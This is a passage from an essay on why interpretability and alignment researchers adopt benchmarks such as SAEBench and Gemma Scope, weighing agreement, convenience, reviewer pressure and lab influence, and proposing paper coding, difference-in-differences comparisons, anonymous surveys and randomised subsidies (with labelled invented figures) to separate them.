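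Papers from 2026 still use both suites. Chen and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen, used the original Gemma Scope for steering, one of the tasks for which the DeepMind team had come to prefer other methods. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, an audit of the tools that practitioners rely on, used Gemma Scope 2 to test whether features respond to the same meaning in different languages. It found features with labels about content that missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, a difference the labels did not indicate.

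These examples show that some researchers kept using the suites after the makers came to think less of the method. They can't show whether use rose or fell, because there could be just as many examples even if most researchers were leaving the field.

A brief search found no published count of SAE papers before and after March 2025. The closest substitute is the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers 138 studies: one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn that these counts are "not a publication-growth curve". They chose the studies for a critical review rather than a census, and dated each by the version they cited. OpenAI's 2024 paper on scaling SAEs, for example, is dated 2025 because it appeared at a conference that year. The counts are also yearly, so they don't separate studies from before and after March 2025.

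Even a complete count of SAE papers would need to be compared with the total number of papers. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions, up 68% from 11,603 the year before. If the number of SAE papers submitted had risen by 50% over the same period, their share of all submissions would have fallen by about 11%.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes meeting people who say that SAEs don't work, and suggests that the DeepMind post was the turning point. The essay attributes much of the earlier enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and mentoring of many young researchers. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly blamed a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

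Both comments support the idea that prominent people at labs shape what others work on. But they are two people's impressions, and the critic had doubted interpretability for years. The essay says that the DeepMind team was "stopping work" on SAEs, although the team had said explicitly that it was not committing to give them up. If others remembered the post this way, they were reacting to a stronger message than the team had sent.

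### Why the experiment is imperfect

Research takes time to publish, so many papers from late 2025 describe projects that began before the March post. A doctoral student who had already spent six months on Gemma Scope would probably finish the paper even if they found the post persuasive. Any early count of papers would therefore understate how much researchers responded to the post.

Anthropic, meanwhile, continued to study circuits with tools closely related to SAEs, including cross-layer transcoders, which trace a computation through several layers of a model. Google's technical paper credits this work with showing the value of such tools. Researchers who follow the labs could have kept using SAEs because Anthropic's example mattered more to them than Google DeepMind's doubts. Lab influence would then explain the stable use of SAEs, even though it looked like independence from the labs.

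Lieberum and colleagues' original suite remains available, but Gemma Scope 2 made it easier to do SAE research on the newer Gemma 3 models. Its makers also planned to update the teaching material of ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers, to use the new suite. The lab's free tools stayed the same for about nine months after its opinion changed, from March to December 2025, which is short compared with the time it takes to plan, run and publish a study.

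The team published its doubts on a forum that alignment researchers read. But in its official announcement of Gemma Scope 2, Google called the tools "cutting-edge" and didn't mention that the team had cut back its own work on them. A researcher who read only the announcement might reasonably have concluded that the lab was more enthusiastic than ever.

The purpose of SAE papers may also have changed while their number stayed the same. Korznikov and colleagues cite the March post as one of the negative results that motivated their study. If the post led other groups to test SAEs, it may have increased the number of SAE papers while reducing the number of researchers who believed in the method. To detect this, someone would have to record whether each paper relied on SAEs, tried to improve them or tested whether they work.

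The DeepMind team published its evidence together with its opinion. If use of sparse autoencoders fell after March 2025, some researchers may have stopped because a respected lab had lost confidence, and others because they found the comparison with linear probes convincing. Counting papers would not show how many researchers deferred to the lab and how many agreed with its evidence.

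## Which observations would separate the explanations

Google DeepMind's change of mind in March 2025 was hard to interpret because the team published its opinion and its evidence together. We would learn more from an event that changes only one cause of adoption, or one for which the four explanations imply different outcomes. The table lists eight candidate events. Each row assumes that one test is already popular, and each column shows what we would expect if only that column's explanation were true.

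| Observation | Agreement | Convenience | Reviewers | Lab influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival test becomes equally cheap | Little change | Users who prefer the rival switch | Little change until reviewers accept the rival | Little change unless a lab backs the rival |
| Someone publishes a serious validity flaw | Use falls as the news spreads | Use continues until there is a cheap replacement | Use continues until reviewers stop asking | Use depends on the lab's response |
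| A lab withdraws or adds its support, at the same cost to users | Little change | Little change | Little change at first | Use follows the lab |
| Authors write where no reviewer will judge them | Same use | Same use | Less use | Same use |
| Groups without lab ties build a similar test independently | Fairly likely | Unlikely, because building is expensive | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Researchers pay to build a test when a free one exists | Likely if they think the free one is poor | Rare | Rare unless reviewers reject the free one | Rare unless a lab pays |
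| Private ratings differ from public use | Small gap | A gap that closes if costs are equal | A gap that remains if costs are equal | A gap among people who want a lab's money or jobs |
| Labs rely on the test in their own decisions | Likely | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Likely if the lab trusts the test, unlikely if it only wants publicity |

Several explanations are probably true at once, so the size of a change matters as well as its direction. If a third of a benchmark's users switch when a rival becomes equally convenient, then convenience was keeping about a third of them on the old benchmark, and the rest stayed for other reasons.

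### The most informative observations

The best evidence about convenience comes when a rival test becomes cheaper or easier to run, because the merits of both tests stay the same. If users switch, convenience was keeping them on the old test. If they stay, the reason could be agreement on the old test's merits, pressure from reviewers or the benefit of having comparable results. Papers that skip formal review can then help identify reviewer pressure, because researchers who run the test only for reviewers should leave it out of those papers.

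Researchers' response to a published flaw can also separate agreement from pressure. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin advised against using two of SAEBench's eight metrics. Researchers could count how often papers reported those two before and after the audit, and compare them with the other six. All eight come from the same makers in the same software, so if papers report only those two less often, a lab's reputation or a change in how hard SAEBench is to run can't easily explain it. Authors who cite the audit and still report both scores probably expect readers or reviewers to want the full set. Authors who don't cite it may not know about it, so the study should count them separately.

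Agreement and lab influence are harder to tell apart. People who sincerely trust a lab's judgement and people who judged its test for themselves will both rate the test highly in private and use it when no reviewer is looking. Only a change in the lab's position would separate the two groups, and labs usually give reasons for such a change that might persuade people regardless of who offered them.

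Finding groups that independently invented similar tests would help separate the explanations, since a group can't copy a test it hasn't heard of. But such cases mostly show that people agree on the problem, and truly independent ones are hard to find. CE-Bench, for instance, was developed with good knowledge of SAEBench and compares its results with SAEBench's.

A group that pays to build a test when a free one exists presumably thinks its own will be enough of an improvement to justify the expense. Building a test is weaker evidence of this in academia, where a new benchmark can bring its makers many citations, so evidence from outside academia is useful. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. Many of those in product development and policy found public benchmarks inadequate and were building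 their own, even though the public ones were generally easy to use. One developer of safety tests needed them to match the company's own policy, which no public test could do.

Labs may not rely much on public safety benchmarks either. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop such benchmarks. Those in industry said that their safety evaluations used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five people, recruited mostly through the interviewers' contacts and social media, can't represent an industry, and Anthropic says it uses Petri, its own public tool, to assess its models. If a lab relies on a test, that is fairly good evidence that its staff think the test works. We learn much less when a lab doesn't rely on a public test, because it may ignore a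 good one if it has better private data.

Reliance can also be one-sided. Hardy and colleagues found that a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. An observer should therefore ask which decisions a score has changed, not just whether the lab runs the test.

### What researchers already say about their choices

The closest existing study is about software that generates text. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 61. Of the survey respondents, 55% put existing standards and practices among the top three considerations guiding their evaluations, compared with 36% for the availability of datasets and metrics. By their own accounts, then, more respondents were guided by convention than by convenience. But the survey didn't separate the reasons for following existing standards,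 which might include meeting reviewers' expectations, making results comparable or believing the standards are sound.

In the same survey, 85% of respondents always or often used automatic metrics, which score a text by formula, but only 50% agreed that such metrics were reliable. So at least 35% used them regularly without agreeing that they were reliable. This counts against the agreement explanation for those people, but it fits convenience and pressure from reviewers equally well. The respondents weren't a representative sample, and Zhou and colleagues call their figures only indicative.

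*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) found a similar pattern among eight computer science researchers, who distrusted language model leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. The NLP researchers described pressure to compare their work with the best models, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy described none. Since distrust was common across the fields, this suggests that a field's norms matter more than its members' opinions. However, only three of the eight worked in NLP, and five had barely heard of leaderboards before the study.

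Hardy and colleagues borrowed a theory from research on information technology. In this theory, whether people adopt a tool depends on how well they expect it to perform, how much effort it takes, whether others think they should use it, and whether infrastructure exists to support it. Expected performance roughly corresponds to the agreement explanation, effort and infrastructure to convenience, and other people's expectations to pressure from reviewers or labs. Public benchmarks did well on everything except expected performance, where they disappointed people in product and policy work.

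Academic interviewees were more content with benchmarks. One valued them because "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". Another interviewee in research thought a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. Both had reasons to use a popular test whether or not it was valid.

These studies record what people think, but not what they would have done if the costs or reviewers had been different. Researchers could find this out for alignment benchmarks by combining a reading of papers, a comparison over time and a survey.

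### Coding reasons and use

The study could begin with a random sample of about 200 papers that cite SAEBench, AxBench or MIB. Two people would read each paper separately and record the stated reason for choosing the benchmark. The categories might be validity, cost or availability, comparison with earlier work, a reviewer's request, a lab's recommendation and no reason given. "Following previous work" needs its own category because it is compatible with all four explanations.

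The coders would also record whether the authors only cited the test, ran it as a side check, reported it as a main result or rested their conclusion on it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' reading of 184 interpretability papers suggests that this coding is practical. Benchmark developers often can't supply this information themselves. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether anybody used it.

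Lamsiyah and colleagues published a register of the 138 SAE studies they reviewed, which would be a good place to try out the categories. It would be a poor source for the final sample because they picked the studies for a critical review, and studies picked that way may discuss evaluation more carefully than most.

Social scientists have done something similar. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, collected 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, covering 50 separate tasks. Researchers mostly justified their prompts by citing instructions written for human annotators, earlier literature or a small experiment of their own. For eight of the tasks, they reported no attempt to validate the measurements.

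Many alignment papers will probably give no reason for their choice of benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% came with a justification of why they were a valid measure of something important. The review covered 445 articles, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). People who only use a benchmark have less reason to justify it than the people who made it.

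Coders can partly make up for this by looking for signs that the authors examined the test. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) applies this approach to two old standard datasets, using 15 papers that rely on each. Its questions include whether the authors described the dataset's contents, gave an example from it and analysed whether it suited their purpose. Authors who chose a test for its validity should be able to do at least some of this.

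The two coders will sometimes agree by luck, and Desai and colleagues warn that simple percentages of agreement hide this. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder decides that 70% of papers give no reason and 30% give one, and they agree on 80% of papers. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Agreement is therefore only moderate despite the apparently high 80% rate, and the coders should clarify their categories before they continue.

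### Comparing use before and after a release

Coding shows what authors wrote, but not how use changes when a test becomes easier to run. A difference-in-differences study can estimate this by comparing the change in use of a model that received free tools with that of a similar model that received none. Murray and colleagues used the same logic to study access to engineered mice.

Gemma Scope is poorly suited to a before-and-after comparison because Google released the smallest Gemma 2 model on the same day as the SAEs. Gemma 3 is a better case because researchers had most of its models from March 2025, about nine months before Gemma Scope 2 appeared. The control should be an open model of similar size and age for which nobody released a large suite of SAEs during the study, which rules out the Llama model covered by Llama Scope.

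The numbers below are invented. They count papers per quarter with experiments on each model's internals.

| | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that received free SAEs | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Similar model that received none | 16 | 28 | +12 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(50 − 20) − (28 − 16) = 18 papers per quarter

With a simple before-and-after comparison, researchers would have attributed all 30 extra papers to the release. Judging by the second model, 12 of them would have appeared anyway, perhaps because interpretability was growing. To study tests rather than models, researchers could run the same calculation on the number of papers that report a given SAE-based test on each model.

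The estimate is correct only if use of both models would have risen by the same amount without the release. This assumption is called parallel trends. Researchers can't check it directly, because they can't see what would have happened without the release, but they can check whether use of the two models was growing at the same pace beforehand.

The assumption also depends on whether growth is compared in number of papers or in percentages. Use of the second model rose by 75%. If use of the first model would also have risen by 75% without the release, it would have reached 35 papers, and the effect is 15 papers instead of 18. Researchers should decide which version of the assumption is more plausible before they see the results.

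Parallel trends could fail here in several ways. Google said it released Gemma Scope 2 in response to a surge of work with SAEs, and if much of that work was on Gemma, use of Gemma 3 may already have been rising faster than use of the comparison model. A new version of either model could draw users away. Researchers might also switch from one model to the other. Suppose six of the papers on Gemma 3 would otherwise have used the comparison model. That model would then have reached 34 papers, a rise of 18, and the true effect on Gemma 3 would be 30 − 18 = 12 papers, six of them papers that had only switched models.

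Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, ran a study of this type on Meta's release of the language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. The study compared the activity of about 6,400 language model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of about 4,800 contributors to popular projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40–140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

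A clean comparison was hard to find. Habibi couldn't use other AI researchers as the comparison group because LLaMA probably affected them too, but programmers outside AI may not have been exposed to other causes of excitement about language models. The researchers' activity was already rising somewhat faster than the programmers' before the release. OpenAI also released GPT-4 less than three weeks later, so Habibi repeated the analysis using only the 17 days after LLaMA's release and found a smaller but still significant rise. The data didn't show who had used LLaMA, and Habibi avoids strong causal claims. A study of Gemma 3 could identify users by reading their papers, though it would have to wait longer for the papers to appear.

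A lab's release of a tool also both makes research easier and signals the lab's interest, so an effect of 18 papers could reflect convenience, lab influence or both. Repeating the calculation for university tools, such as Llama Scope from researchers at Fudan University, would help separate the two. If equally good tools attract similar numbers of users whoever makes them, the lab's name has little effect.

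### An anonymous survey

A survey could ask researchers which tests they used in the past year and how valid they think each one is. It would then ask which test they would choose if every test took the same time, money and computing power. Finally, it would ask them to guess how their colleagues answered.

The gaps between the answers are more informative than any single answer. The results in this table are invented.

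| Comparison | Result for test A | What would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use and choice at equal cost | 70% use it; 40% would choose it | Convenience |
| Choice at equal cost and validity rating | 40% would choose it; 25% rate it the most valid | Reviewers, labs or the benefit of comparable results |
| Guesses about colleagues and their real ratings | The average guess is that 60% rate it the most valid; 25% do | Pluralistic ignorance, which helps reviewers' expectations persist |

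If agreement explained the popularity of test A, all these figures would be close to 70%. The table shows net differences, so the analysis should also follow individuals. Some people may use test A only because it is cheap, while others want to use it but can't afford it.

Two more questions would help explain the 15-point gap between choice and validity. The first is which tests people would choose if earlier results were available for every test, so that no test had an advantage in comparability. The second is which tests they would run if no reviewer would see the paper.

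Detecting lab influence would take a small experiment, since people may not notice it or want to admit it. The survey could describe a little-known benchmark from a frontier lab and tell a random half of respondents who made it. If that half rates the benchmark higher than the other half does, the lab's name is affecting their judgement. They might be right to trust the name, but their ratings would not be independent of the lab.

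The survey by Michael and colleagues is the best model for the guessing questions. They asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a statement and then what share of their colleagues would agree, in steps of 20 percentage points. Respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses were the least accurate group. The survey also asked whether private firms had too much influence on the field. Of those who took a side, 74% thought they did, including 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry. Someone who holds this opinion about the whole field may still choose benchmarks freely.

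About 31% of those respondents, roughly 100 people, worked on interpretability and analysis, so a survey of this field could get enough answers to be useful. With 100 responses from a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the survey could detect the larger gaps in the table but not small ones.

The bigger problem is that the people who answer a survey may not represent the field. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 37% of respondents heard about it through Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. A better survey would invite a random sample of authors personally and follow up with those who don't reply. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) also lists misunderstandings and inaccurate self-reports among the usual weaknesses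 of online surveys.

*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) used a question format that could reduce some of this error. Its survey of graduate students combined belief and practice in the same question, with answers such as "I found it important, and I have done it", so respondents could admit to a gap between the two with one click. Anonymity also matters, especially for people who hope to work at a lab whose test they dislike. In such a small field, an employer and a research topic may be enough to identify someone, so the survey should ask about lab ties only in broad categories.

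### Randomising the subsidy

The strongest evidence would come from choosing at random which artifacts to make easier to use. A funder could take pairs of comparable artifacts, such as two tests of steering with no usable code, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets working software, documentation and free hosting. The more promising artifact in a pair would be no more likely to get this support, so a large and consistent difference in later use would be due to the support.

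Six artifacts would be too few for much confidence because they make only three pairs. The subsidised artifact would become the more popular one in all three pairs one time in eight by chance alone.

Randomising research groups may be more practical. Some would get a voucher for computing time and technical help with test A, some would get one for whichever test they preferred, and some would get nothing. Comparing the first group with the third would show how much a lower cost increases the use of test A. The second group's choices would show which test researchers prefer when costs are equal, without asking them a hypothetical question.

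By a standard calculation, a voucher experiment would need about 90 groups with the voucher and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 50% in the share of groups that run test A. Interpretability may not have that many groups willing to take part.

There are other difficulties:

- Training SAEs on the scale of Gemma Scope would cost too much for most funders, so the subsidy would probably have to cover software and running costs.
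- Groups without a voucher may borrow code from groups with one, which would make the effect look smaller.
- Recipients may run the test out of gratitude or take the voucher as a sign that experts approve of it. The funder should tell everyone that it picked the recipients at random.
- The results would take a year or more to reach published papers, by which time a newer test might have replaced both.

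The funder should keep tracking the use of test A after the vouchers run out. If groups stop using it, the money was keeping them on it. If they continue, they may have come to value the test, or they may not want to abandon the code they have written and the results they have collected.

### Whether stated reasons are rationalisations

Researchers may not know why they chose a benchmark, or may not admit it, since "it measures the right thing" sounds better in a paper than "it was free". If so, the coding and much of the survey would record respectable reasons instead of the real ones, and would exaggerate agreement. Anonymity can help people admit reasons they are hiding, but it doesn't correct for self-deception.

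Researchers can partly check the reasons groups give for using a test by recording them beforehand, then seeing which groups switch when a rival becomes cheaper. Suppose 40 groups say they use test A because it is valid and another 40 because it is cheap to run, and a rival then becomes just as cheap. If 4 of the groups that cited validity switch, compared with 20 of those that cited cost, their reasons predicted what they did. If 18 of the groups that cited validity switch, and still 20 of the others, the claims about validity were mostly rationalisations, or else the people who made them had never compared the two tests.

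Even the first result wouldn't prove that the groups that stayed with test A had judged it on its merits. They might have feared reviewers or wanted to keep their results comparable, and cited validity because it sounded better. Some may have started using test A because it was free and come to believe in it only after a year of use. Their response to a published flaw would be better evidence of their motives, because people who care about validity should be the first to drop a metric that doesn't work.
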